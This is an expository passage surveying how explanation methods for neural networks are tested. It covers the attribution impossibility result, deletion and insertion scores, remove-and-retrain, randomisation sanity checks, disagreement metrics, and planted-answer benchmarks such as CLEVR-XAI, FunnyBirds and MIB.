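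Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that if features are correlated, no ranking of them by importance to the whole model can be faithful to each model, stable under retraining, and complete. Complete here means that the ranking orders every pair of features, not that attributions add up. They checked the four-line proof by computer. Suppose two training runs on the same data produce one model that relies more on income and another that relies more on the ratio of debt to income. A complete ranking must put one of these features first, and a stable ranking must keep that order for both models, so a ranking that is both complete and stable is unfaithful to one of them.

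The proof assumes that retraining can reverse the order, and the paper gives evidence that it often does. Rankings were unstable in 68 per cent of 77 public datasets. In theory, two training runs should disagree half the time about the order of two interchangeable features, and on a breast cancer dataset they disagreed 48 per cent of the time. Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging SHAP values over at least 25 retrained models, which brings reversals below 1 per cent but leaves interchangeable features tied. Whether averaging helps depends on what the engineer is inspecting, because the average gives some information about the data but may hide a fault in the one model that the bank uses.

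A method can give one score to a group of features that act together, instead of scoring each feature separately. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that ordinary attributions fail even for very simple functions with a single group of correlated features, and that attributions to groups can succeed. Sarpong and Commey describe the Shapley–Taylor index, which measures interactions by scoring pairs or larger sets of features as well as single features. In the loan example it would produce three bars: 0.2 for income, 0.1 for debt and 0.3 for the two together. That chart distinguishes the model with an interaction from the one without. But twenty features form 190 pairs, so on a realistic model the reader would need some way to filter the bars.

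## Computed tests: removing inputs, randomising the model and comparing scores

Proofs show that an attribution method can mislead, but not how often it does so on the networks people train in practice. Researchers try to measure this with computed tests, which involve no participants and are therefore functionally-grounded in Doshi-Velez and Kim's scheme. Many of these tests are based on the idea that if a heatmap marks the parts of an input that matter to the model, removing those parts should change the output.

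### Deletion and insertion

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) turned this idea into two scores in *RISE*. They used the scores to evaluate their own explanation method, which hides random parts of a photograph thousands of times and averages the results. Others had judged heatmaps by how well they matched boxes that people had drawn around objects. Petsiuk and colleagues object that this can count a correct explanation as wrong. If a network recognises a car by the road beneath it, a faithful heatmap marks the road, which is useful to someone looking for faults but lies outside the box.

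*Deletion* removes inputs in order of attribution, highest first, and records the output after each step. The score is the area under the resulting curve. A small area is good, because it means the output fell early. Suppose a model has four inputs and an output of 0.9, and two explanation methods rank the inputs differently:

| Share of inputs removed | 0 | ¼ | ½ | ¾ | 1 | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
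| First ranking | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.375 |
| Second ranking | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.525 |

Each step adds its width times the curve's average height over that step, so the first area is ¼ × (0.7 + 0.4 + 0.25 + 0.15) = 0.375. The first ranking scores better.

*Insertion* starts with every input removed and puts them back, highest attribution first, and a larger area is better. If the second ranking is the exact reverse of the first, the insertion areas can be worked out from the table, because putting inputs back in the first order produces the same partial inputs as removing them in the second order, but in reverse sequence. The first ranking then has an insertion area of 0.525 and the second 0.375, so both scores favour the first.

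Both scores depend only on the order of the attributions, so a method that gives the top input a bar ten times as long as the next scores the same as one that makes the two bars almost equal, if they rank the inputs in the same order. Curves of different shapes can also have the same area. *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* (2022), which extends the tests to models that output a quantity, discusses a photograph of an albatross with a deletion area of 0.27 and takes this to mean that about 27 per cent of the pixels must be removed before the network no longer recognises the bird at all. That would be exact only if the output stayed at 1 and then dropped straight to 0. In the table, the output for the first ranking loses almost half its value at the first step and is still falling at the last.

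The analyst also has to choose what replaces the removed pixels, and that choice can create false evidence. For example, if the analyst pastes an oval patch of pixels onto a plain grey canvas, the network may classify it as a balloon. Petsiuk and colleagues therefore start insertion from a heavily blurred copy of the photograph, which has no sharp edges. For deletion they use a constant colour, because a good classifier can infer the contents of a small blurred patch from its surroundings.

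### Remove and retrain

The balloon example illustrates a general problem. A network learns from whole photographs, and nothing in its training determines what it should output for a photograph full of grey holes. When the output falls, the cause may be the loss of important pixels or the holes themselves.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how much the unfamiliar look of images with missing pixels lowers a network's accuracy. They used ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs, and replaced a random 90 per cent of each photograph's pixels with the average colour. A network's accuracy fell from 76.68 per cent on intact photographs to 0.5 per cent on the altered ones, but a new network trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53 per cent. The unfamiliar look of the images,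 rather than lost information, therefore caused more than four fifths of the drop.

Their answer is *remove and retrain*, or ROAR:

1. Compute attributions for every image in the training and test sets.
2. In each image, replace the highest-ranked 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 per cent of pixels with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images.

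Lower accuracy indicates a better explanation method, because its ranking removed information that the network needed even after retraining. Hooker and colleagues first tried this on artificial data with sixteen features, only four of them informative, using a ranking that deliberately put the uninformative ones first. Accuracy fell quickly without retraining, as if the ranking were good, but with retraining it stayed level until all the uninformative features, 75 per cent of the total, had been removed.

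They then compared explanation methods with two rankings that ignore the network: a random one and one from an edge-detecting filter. On three large image datasets, plain gradients, integrated gradients and *guided backpropagation* (a version of the gradient that discards negative values on the way back through the network) did no better than the random ranking and mostly did worse. Squaring the attributions before ranking them, which removes their sign, lifted the same methods slightly above random. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which combine the results from fifteen noisy copies of each image, did far better. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) also found that integrated gradients scored poorly on ROAR, and took this as evidence that satisfying axioms cannot replace testing on a benchmark.

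ROAR requires a lot of retraining. Hooker and colleagues created 540 altered datasets and trained five networks on each, for a total of 2,700 training runs. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* and *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) both ran ROAR only on CIFAR-10, a collection of very small images, because of the amount of retraining. An auditor who can query a model but has no access to its training data cannot run the test.

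A more serious problem is that ROAR no longer tests the model under inspection. *GANMEX* (2020) points out that the score mostly indicates how well a method finds the dataset's key features. Suppose a network recognises horses by a photographer's watermark, and a heatmap correctly marks the watermark. Deletion would reveal this, since covering the watermark makes the output fall sharply. Under ROAR, the new network never sees the watermark, learns to recognise the horses themselves, and stays accurate, so the correct heatmap gets a poor score. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that duplicated information can delay the fall in accuracy. They expect a sudden drop once the last duplicate has gone, but that would not show which duplicate the original network used. For finding faults in a particular model, deletion with carefully chosen replacement values is closer to what an engineer needs.

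ROAR scores can also improve when a heatmap gets worse. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, blurred heatmaps and reran the test. Blurring uses only the heatmap, so it cannot add information about the network. It still improved the average score in 76 of 81 comparisons under ROAR and 78 of 81 under ROAD, a variant of ROAR meant to remove other biases.

The cause seems to be the shape of the removed regions. When Song and colleagues removed a random half of the pixels from photographs of birds, a retrained network still reached 71 per cent accuracy. When they removed a single randomly placed rectangle of the same area, it reached 28 per cent. Neighbouring pixels resemble each other, so a network can compensate for scattered gaps but not for one large one. Across the methods they tested, the smoothness of the heatmaps accounted for 82 to 95 per cent of the variation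 in accuracy. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* had already reported that smoothing its heatmaps brought their ROAR results level with Grad-CAM's. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad tend to remove whole objects, so some of their lead may come from the shape of what they remove.

Song and colleagues recommend reporting the smoothness of heatmaps alongside their ROAR scores. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026), which gives recommendations for software that analyses tissue samples, however, still advises using either insertion and deletion or ROAR to check the faithfulness of RISE heatmaps. It also advises checking that the heatmaps overlap with regions marked by experts.

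### Randomising the model

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) designed two tests that keep the input the same and change the model. An explanation of a trained network should depend on what the network has learned, so destroying that learning should change the heatmap.

The *parameter randomisation test* replaces a network's learned parameters with random values. It starts at the layer next to the output and works back towards the input until every layer is random, producing a new heatmap at each stage. A second version randomises one layer at a time and leaves the others as trained. The *data randomisation test* shuffles the labels of the training images and trains a network until it has memorised more than 95 per cent of them. It then compares the network's heatmaps with those of a network trained on the correct labels. If heatmaps of CT scans looked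 the same when the network was trained on randomly assigned diagnoses, they could not explain the relationship between scan and diagnosis.

Adebayo and colleagues used four measures to compare pairs of heatmaps. Two are rank correlations, calculated with and without the signs of the attributions, which measure how similarly the heatmaps rank pixels by importance. The third, the structural similarity index (SSIM), compares the heatmaps' visual structure, and the fourth compares the directions of their edges.

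Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed the randomisation test, since their heatmaps changed when the network's layers were randomised. Heatmaps from guided backpropagation barely changed, even when every layer was random. Guided Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju and colleagues had used to bring out stripes and pointed ears, combines guided backpropagation with Grad-CAM, and its heatmaps barely changed either. Such crisp details are therefore weak evidence of what a network has learned.

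For integrated gradients and *gradient × input*, which multiplies each gradient by the pixel's value, the result depended on the measure. The signed rank correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised. The unsigned correlation and the structural similarity stayed high, and a viewer could still make out the photographed bird in the explanation after several blocks of layers had been randomised.

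This explains why looking at heatmaps had misled people. Both methods multiply by pixel values, so the input image is visible in the heatmap whatever the network does. The effect is strongest for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits on a background of zeros. Only the digit can be highlighted, and a viewer may conclude that the network relies on it. Adebayo and colleagues also showed that an edge detector, which uses no network, produces pictures strikingly similar to some heatmaps, and an outline of an object can look like a sensible reason for naming it.

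### Does the task decide the result?

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, reply that a heatmap may stay the same after the model is randomised for reasons unrelated to the explanation method. In MNIST the digit is the only thing in the picture, so even a random network may respond to it. A trained network responds to the digit because it determines the answer. Both heatmaps mark the digit, which is correct for the trained network. ImageNet has a milder form of the problem, because many of its photographs show a single centred object.

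They put this in terms of cause and effect. The task influences both the trained network and the images available for the test, so a fair estimate of how much the network matters has to average over tasks:

Λ(x) = Σₜ [S(x; Mₜ) − S(x; M′)] · P(T = t | X = x).

Here S is the heatmap for image x, Mₜ is a network trained on task t, and M′ is a random network. The last factor is the probability of task t given x. In effect, Adebayo and colleagues included only the usual task for each dataset.

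Yona and Greenfeld then designed tasks for which the heatmaps of a trained network and a random one should highlight different parts of the image. In one, half the digits were missing their bottom half, and the network classified each digit as complete or incomplete. In another, some images contained a rectangle or a circle as well as a digit, and they trained one network to classify the digit and another to classify the added shape. For a third task they put two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Guided backpropagation now gave clearly different heatmaps for trained and random networks, and it highlighted the correct object, as plain gradients did.

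These results refute the claim that guided backpropagation never depends on the model. They don't make it safe to use on ordinary photographs, where its heatmaps still look much the same for an untrained network and a viewer can't tell a correct map from one that looks right by coincidence. The evidence is also limited to example heatmaps from two explanation methods, which Yona and Greenfeld compared by eye. They accept the principle behind the original test but suspect that the test is too weak to separate good methods from bad ones. Passing it shows only that a heatmap depends on the network, possibly in the wrong way.

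Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, looked for the part of the calculation that keeps heatmaps alike when layers are randomised. They computed integrated gradients with and without the final multiplication by the distance between input and baseline. Without it, the heatmaps of photographs looked random from the third randomised layer on, and the structural similarity was about half as high. On text, integrated gradients passed the test even with the multiplication. The text network represents each word by many numbers, and a word's attribution is the sum over all of them, so positive and negative values largely cancel. The averages come from only ten examples of each kind. Computing the heatmap both ways is still worthwhile, because it is easy and shows how much of the heatmap comes from the image.

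### Stability and complexity

Other scores measure whether an explanation is steady and whether it is short. Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues (2026), in *DocXEval*, a large comparison of explanation methods on networks that read scanned documents, use both kinds. Their main stability score is *max-sensitivity*:

max ‖Φ(y) − Φ(x)‖ over all y with ‖y − x‖ ≤ r.

Φ(x) is the list of attributions for input x, and r is a small distance. The score is the largest change in the explanation when x is replaced by any input y within distance r, and lower is better. Testing every y is impossible, so Saifullah and colleagues test ten random ones. Average sensitivity uses the mean change instead of the largest.

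Complexity scores measure how many features share the credit. Suppose one explanation of a loan decision gives four features 70, 10, 10 and 10 per cent of the total attribution, and another gives each of them 25 per cent. The first score is the normalised entropy,

−Σ pₖ log pₖ / log K,

where pₖ is the share of feature k and K is the number of features. It is 0.68 for the first explanation and 1 for the second, and lower means simpler. The Gini index, better known as a measure of income inequality, is 0.45 for the first and 0 for the second, and here higher means simpler. A third score counts the features whose share exceeds a threshold, which Saifullah and colleagues set at 0.001. All four features pass in both cases, so this score finds no difference.

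A useless explanation can score perfectly on all of these measures. A method that always gave all the credit to the first column of a table would produce explanations that never changed and could not be simpler. In experiments by Kokhlikyan and colleagues, the max-sensitivity of integrated gradients on ten photographs averaged 0.29 for a trained network and 0.32 after every layer was randomised, so the score hardly distinguished explanations of the trained network from explanations of the random one. Stability is also not always desirable. If a bank's model switches abruptly from refusal to approval at a certain income, faithful explanations should differ on either side of that income. These scores are useful for choosing between explanations that have already passed a test of faithfulness.

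### When explanation methods disagree

Explanation methods often disagree about the same prediction. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Of these, 22 almost always used more than one method on a prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. They compared which features ranked highest, in what order, and whether each counted for or against the prediction. Hardly anyone compared the attribution values themselves, since a LIME weight and a Shapley value are different quantities.

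Krishna and colleagues turned these habits into six measures. Suppose LIME's three longest bars, in order, are income (for), debt (against) and age (for), while SHAP's are debt (against), income (for) and age (against):

| Measure | What it counts | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | Top features on both lists | 1 |
| Rank agreement | Those also in the same position | ⅓ |
| Sign agreement | Those with the same sign | ⅔ |
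| Signed rank agreement | Those with the same position and sign | 0 |
| Rank correlation | Similarity of the two orders, from −1 to 1 | 0.5 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | Pairs of features in the same order | ⅔ |

Two explanations can agree completely by one measure and not at all by another, so a report that two methods agree means little without the measure and the number of top features compared.

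They applied the measures to six explanation methods on tabular data, news text and photographs. Even on COMPAS, the tabular dataset with the fewest features (seven for each criminal defendant), 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations for some defendants, meaning that one method's ranking partly reversed the other's. Disagreement was generally stronger on the German credit data, which has twenty features, and stronger still on text. For most pairs of methods on the news data, fewer than a tenth of the top eleven words had the same position in both rankings.

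Plain gradients agreed with SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, and gradient × input agreed with integrated gradients, but the two pairs disagreed strongly with each other. This disagreement follows from the formulas, since only the second pair multiplies by the input or its difference from a baseline. The two pairs therefore measure different things, and all four methods can be correct. Two methods may also agree only because the input photograph is visible in both of their maps, so agreement doesn't prove accuracy.

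The size of the pieces also seems to matter for images. LIME and KernelSHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 when they scored regions of a photograph, while integrated gradients and SmoothGrad had one of 0.001 when they scored single pixels. Because the methods differed as well as the pieces, it is unclear how much of the gap is due to either.

In a second study, 25 people from universities and companies each saw five pairs of explanations for predictions on the COMPAS data and said which one they would rely on. When they saw a disagreement, they chose KernelSHAP in 67 per cent of the pairs that included it, and gradient × input in 7 per cent. A third of the reasons they gave concerned the method's theory or how recent its paper was, and another third were that one explanation matched their intuition better. Relying on intuition is dangerous when the purpose is to find faults, because a fault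 is often something the engineer did not expect, and the explanation that reveals it will look wrong.

Krishna and colleagues also asked participants what they do in their own work. Of the fourteen who had met such disagreements, seven relied on personal rules, such as choosing a favourite method or the one with the best documentation, five had no way of deciding, and only two said they would measure faithfulness. The paper's headline figure, that 86 per cent use arbitrary rules or do not know what to do, represents twelve of these fourteen people.

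*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree more, with the developer controlling how much. This spares users a confusing choice between conflicting explanations. But it changes the model to get that agreement, and two methods that agree about the new model may still both be wrong.

### Do the metrics agree?

Krishna and colleagues hoped that better metrics would one day settle such disputes. That requires the metrics to rank methods alike, and Saifullah and colleagues tested whether they do. They applied 13 explanation methods to four networks and eight datasets of letters, forms, receipts and other documents, scored the results with 17 metrics, and calculated how closely the metrics' rankings matched.

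To limit the problem of unfamiliar inputs without retraining, they first tried several replacement values for each kind of input and kept the one that disturbed the network least. For text they chose a special symbol that marks a hidden word, and for page images they chose an average image. This method relies on all the candidates removing information equally well. A replacement that left some information behind would also disturb the network less, as Petsiuk and colleagues had seen with small blurred patches.

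Five faithfulness metrics correlated strongly with each other. One of them, the *area over the perturbation curve*, is the average drop in output during deletion. It is 0.5 for the first ranking in the four-input example and 0.38 for the second. Others were the gap between deleting the most important features first and deleting the least important first, and a version of insertion. Sensitivity-N removes random groups of features and compares each group's total attribution with the change in output. Its correlation with other faithfulness metrics was about 0.5 to 0.65. Among the complexity scores, entropy, the Gini index and the threshold count had correlations of about 0.54 to 0.66.

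Two faithfulness metrics matched none of the others. *Monotonicity* adds features back from least to most important and gives a 1 if the output rises at every step and a 0 otherwise. Nearly every explanation scored 0, because a single small dip is enough. *Infidelity* adds random noise to the input and compares the change in output with the change the attributions predict. It gave almost identical scores to all methods except the two based on attention. Saifullah and colleagues consider both metrics unreliable for their setting. Differences between methods were too small to be statistically significant on many of the remaining metrics, and the researchers advise against ranking methods using only one dataset or model.

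Because the five measures agree, the choice between them matters less, but their agreement is weaker evidence of validity than it looks. All five replace features with the same neutral values and measure the change in output, and two of them are computed from the same set of runs. Evidence of convergent validity is stronger when the measures work in different ways.

The same overlap affects the ranking of methods. *Occlusion*, which did best overall, slides a window across the input, replaces whatever is inside it and records the change in output. Feature ablation is similar, but replaces one fixed piece at a time and uses the change as that piece's attribution. One of the five metrics, faithfulness estimation, also removes one piece at a time and correlates the change with the attribution. Since Saifullah and colleagues used the same pieces and replacement values for the methods and the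 metrics, feature ablation should get a nearly perfect score by construction. Occlusion and feature ablation both far outperformed the rest on that metric. Occlusion may well be the best choice, but the metric gave it an advantage that integrated gradients did not have.

Methods that scored well could also disagree about which inputs mattered. The three that stood out across all the criteria were occlusion, integrated gradients and raw attention, which uses a network's attention weights directly as its measure of importance. Saifullah and colleagues used each of them to find the most important tenth of the features in a network that classifies scanned pages by their text, layout and appearance. Parts of the page image made up 18 per cent of those features under integrated gradients, 59 per cent under occlusion and 83 per cent under raw attention, although raw attention cannot assign any importance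 to layout. On a dataset of receipts, integrated gradients and occlusion both put the image's share at zero, and Saifullah and colleagues suggest that developers could drop the image from tasks of that kind to save computation. For the classifier, two of the best-scoring methods would support opposite decisions about the same saving, and an engineer would have to train a network without the images to find out which was right.

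## Tests with a planted answer

When occlusion and integrated gradients disagree about a scanned page, nobody can look up which is right. Researchers therefore create cases in which they know the right explanation in advance and check whether a method finds it. Some build the data so that only one region of each input helps with the task. Others deliberately train a network on a false cue, such as a hospital tag that appears only in X-rays of young children. A third group builds networks whose internal mechanism they designed themselves.

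*A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) says that "ground truth" can mean either the relationships in the data or the features that influence the model's prediction. An explanation method has to find those features, but a researcher who builds a dataset controls only the relationships in the data. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), who planted an answer to test people in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, warn that a model with high accuracy may not use the intended features.

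Careful design can rule out some alternatives to the planted answer. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) places circles, squares and triangles on busy backgrounds from the *Where's Waldo?* pictures. Every class has the same mix of backgrounds, so the background cannot help a network tell the shapes apart. But the network may still recognise a triangle by its corners alone.

### Measuring overlap

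To score a heatmap, researchers compare it with a mask, the set of pixels that should matter. Suppose an image has ten pixels, A to D form the true region, and an explanation method produces these attributions:

| Pixel | A | B | C | D | E | F | Other four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the true region | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Attribution | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0 |

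Four measures are common:

- The *pointing game* checks whether the pixel with the highest attribution lies in the true region. Here it is A, so the heatmap scores a hit.
- *Intersection over union* (IoU) marks every pixel above a threshold, then divides the number of pixels in both the marked set and the true region by the number in either. A threshold of 0.10 marks A, B, E and F, which gives 2/6 or 0.33. A threshold of 0.04 also marks C and D, and the score doubles to 0.67.
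- *Relevance mass accuracy* is the share of all attribution that falls inside the region, here 0.60.
- *Relevance rank accuracy* takes as many top pixels as the region contains and counts the share that lie inside it. The top four are A, E, B and F, so the score is 0.50.

Arras, Osman and Samek (2020) introduced the last two in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*. They object that IoU favours heatmaps that cover the whole object, even though a network may use only part of it. If a method gave all its attribution to pixel A, its mass accuracy would be a perfect 1, but its IoU would be 0.25.

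The size of the region also affects mass accuracy. A heatmap that spread its attribution evenly over the ten pixels would score 0.40, because the region covers 40 per cent of the image. The pointing game has a similar weakness on ordinary photographs, where always pointing at the centre scores well.

### CLEVR-XAI

Arras and colleagues built their benchmark from CLEVR, a collection of computer-drawn scenes with questions about them. Each of their 10,000 images shows three to ten objects on a plain grey surface. A typical simple question is what material the tiny cyan sphere is made of, and its mask consists of that sphere's pixels. Because different questions about the same image have different masks, a method that just outlines every object scores badly.

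They trained a network that answered 98.2 per cent of the 39,761 simple questions correctly, and compared ten explanation methods on the correct answers. The best was *layer-wise relevance propagation* (LRP), which passes the output score back through the network and divides it at each layer in proportion to what each unit contributed. These are average scores for five of the methods:

| Method | Mass accuracy | Rank accuracy | Mass accuracy, large objects only |
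|---|---|---|---|
| LRP | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.91 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.71 | 0.53 | 0.80 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.76 |
| Plain gradients | 0.49 | 0.34 | 0.82 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.29 |

The results overstate how well the methods would work in practice, because Arras and colleagues chose the settings for each method that scored best on the same benchmark. Integrated gradients scored 0.71 with the average colour as its baseline, but only 0.27 with the usual black baseline. An engineer inspecting a real network has no mask to tune against, so would not know which baseline to trust.

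The ranking also contradicts the randomisation tests, which Grad-CAM passed and guided backpropagation failed. Arras and colleagues suspect that randomising a network makes the test too far removed from the prediction that needs explaining. Their result for guided backpropagation agrees with what Yona and Greenfeld found when they designed tasks in which only one of several objects mattered. Grad-CAM's low score is probably partly due to its coarse grid, since its rank accuracy rose from 0.17 to 0.55 for large objects.

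This test assumes that the network uses the object in the question. To check, Arras and colleagues looked separately at questions about colour, since a network can only learn an object's colour from the object itself. The scores were nearly the same as for all simple questions, at 0.87 for LRP and 0.70 for integrated gradients. They conclude that the network relies on the target object whatever the question. This evidence about the network is indirect, because it comes from the heatmaps being tested. They also acknowledge that the masks leave out shadows, which could help a network identify a shape. A heatmap that correctly marked a shadow would therefore score lower.

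### FunnyBirds

In *FunnyBirds*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023) measure what the network uses instead of inferring it from the data. They drew 50 species of cartoon bird, each with its own combination of beak, wings, feet, eyes and tail. Because software renders every picture, they can produce the same bird without its beak and see how far the network's output falls.

Ordinary deletion tests leave holes in images, which makes networks' predictions unreliable because the networks weren't trained on such images. Hesse and colleagues avoided this by removing random parts, such as a bird's beak, from half of the 50,000 training images. When the remaining parts fitted several species, they counted all of those species as correct during training.

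Their *correctness* score compares two rankings of the five parts, one by the fall in output when each part disappears and one by the attribution inside each part:

correctness = ½ + (1/2N) Σ ρₙ.

Here N is the number of test images and ρₙ is the rank correlation for image n. A heatmap that swaps the top two parts but gets the rest right has ρ = 0.9 and scores 0.95. Random rankings score 0.5 on average.

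A second score, *completeness*, reflects whether the parts marked as important are enough to preserve the prediction and whether removing them changes it, with a penalty for marking irrelevant parts. The third, *contrastivity*, uses two other species that each share a different pair of parts with the bird in the picture. The heatmap for each species should favour the parts that species shares. The overall score is the mean of the three. Results for three network designs, with the overall score first and correctness second, were:

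| Method | VGG16 | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.85 / 0.67 | 0.81 / 0.59 | 0.82 / 0.65 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.86 / 0.75 | 0.69 / 0.55 | 0.66 / 0.70 |
| RISE | 0.78 / 0.73 | 0.62 / 0.56 | 0.77 / 0.79 |
| LIME | 0.30 / 0 | 0.29 / 0 | 0.30 / 0 |

The methods were weakest on correctness. The score of 0.59 for integrated gradients on ResNet-50 corresponds to an average rank correlation of only 0.18. The methods were fairly good at finding the parts that mattered but poor at ranking them. Hesse and colleagues allow that the low scores may instead arise because a separate score for each part is too simple a description of the network. Removing one part at a time treats the parts as independent, but a network may respond to a beak and a tail together, just as the loan model responded to income and debt together.

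LIME's overall score is misleading because it counts untested properties as failures. Hesse and colleagues treated LIME's output as a yes-or-no map with no degrees of importance, so they gave it zero for correctness and contrastivity without testing either. On completeness, it scored between 0.86 and 0.91, about as well as integrated gradients. Hesse and colleagues also doubt that a single score is enough to compare methods.

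They also checked whether the networks relied on anything besides the bird. For all but one of the networks, removing a background object lowered the output by less than 5 per cent in at least 99 per cent of cases. When they removed all five parts of the bird, classification was no better than guessing, which confirmed that the networks could not identify the species from the background. They left misclassified birds out of one of the completeness measures because it assumes that the network needs particular parts.

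### False cues that nobody suspects

In both benchmarks the network does what its designers wanted, but someone looking for faults needs to detect when a network relies on something it should not. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, trained such networks to estimate bone age from hand X-rays, grade knee X-rays and recognise dog breeds. They added a cue, either a small text tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background, to the training images of a single class.

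To check that a network had learned the cue, they took images that it did not assign to the affected class, added the cue, and counted how often the prediction switched to that class. They called a network faulty if the prediction switched for more than 85 per cent of the images, and sound if it switched for less than 10 per cent for every cue and class. This check uses no explanation method, so it avoids the circularity in CLEVR-XAI.

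They then compared heatmaps using the structural similarity index, on which they read 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. The results for the tag on hand X-rays were:

| Comparison | Plain gradients | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty network on tagged images, against a map of the tag alone | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Faulty against sound network, both on untagged images | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
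| Sound network on tagged images, against a map of the tag alone | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.61 |

The first row shows that the methods could find a visible cue when the image contained it. None of them reliably revealed the blurred background. The last row shows a false alarm, since the heatmaps moderately highlighted the tag even for networks that did not use it. A highlighted tag, like the long bar for "Posting" in the newsgroup example, is therefore only a reason to test further.

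The middle row covers the case of an engineer who does not know about the tag and has only untagged images. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the methods do not expose the fault in this case. The low values for the two gradient methods mean that the heatmaps of faulty and sound networks did differ, but this is little help in practice because the engineer has no sound copy of the network for comparison, and two sound networks might also produce different heatmaps.

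Adebayo and colleagues also ran a study with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Some had a warning about possible false cues and others did not. Besides heatmaps from SmoothGrad, the study tested TCAV, which scores how much a class depends on a concept the user has defined, and influence functions, which rank the training images by their effect on a prediction. The median ratings were:

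| Explanation | Sound, no warning | Sound, warning | Faulty, no warning | Faulty, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Without a warning, each kind of explanation lowered the faulty model's rating from 4 to 3, which indicates doubt rather than rejection. Only people who had both a warning and TCAV rejected it. The ratings look noisy, since people with a warning but no explanation preferred the faulty model to the sound one. Still, nothing in the table suggests that these explanations help people find a fault they do not already suspect.

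Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) reply in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* that the explanations contain the information but people cannot see it. They criticise the similarity measure, which gave a heatmap of pure noise a score of 0.965 for finding a known cue and an ideal heatmap 1.000. They instead trained a classifier to tell from an explanation whether it came from a faulty or a sound network. For each cue, they trained 100 networks of each kind on drawings of simple shapes and kept 30 of each for the final test.

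When the cue was a small square in the corner, the classifier answered correctly from the heatmaps 80 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. On images without the square, it was right 84 per cent of the time for the affected class but only 59 per cent for other classes. This weakens the claim that the heatmaps hold no trace of an unseen cue. However, the classifier had learned from 70 networks with exactly that fault, and an engineer facing an unknown fault has no such examples.

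### Networks with a known mechanism

*XAI-Units* (2025) argues for testing attributions on handcrafted models, because a trained network may not follow the rule behind its data. Researchers take a similar approach when they look inside language models for *circuits*, the sets of internal components and connections that carry out a particular task.

InterpBench is a collection of small networks with known circuits. Building one starts with a short program written in a language whose operations match those of a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. A compiler called Tracr turns the program into a working network. A second network then learns to carry out the same computation through the same circuit, but with weights more like those that ordinary training produces.

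*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark for methods that look inside language models. It includes a network with a planted circuit, trained to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", where the correct answer is Mary. Each method scores every connection in the network for importance. The benchmark reports the AUROC, which is the chance that a connection from the planted circuit scores higher than one from outside it.

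The obvious method is *activation patching*, which replaces the signal on one connection with the signal from a different sentence and records how the output changes. This takes a separate run for every connection, so researchers often use gradients to estimate all the changes at once. The best score on the planted circuit was 0.81, from an estimate based on the idea of integrated gradients. Exact patching scored 0.28, worse than random scores at 0.44. Random scores should average 0.5, so small gaps between methods mean little.

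For ordinary language models nobody knows the true circuit, so Mueller and colleagues test whether a proposed circuit C reproduces the behaviour of the full network N:

f(C) = [m(C) − m(∅)] / [m(N) − m(∅)].

Here m is how much higher the network scores the right name than the name that would be right in the altered sentence, and ∅ is the network with every component's signal replaced. A circuit that matches the full network has f = 1. The benchmark averages the distance between f and 1 over circuits of different sizes, so 0 is best. On GPT-2 Small, an older language model, exact patching got 0.02 and random circuits got 0.75.

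Exact patching ranked first on GPT-2 but last on the planted circuit, so a method's success at reproducing behaviour did not predict its success at finding the planted connections. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they may have run exact patching on too few examples because it is slow, and that testing connections one at a time misses their joint effects.

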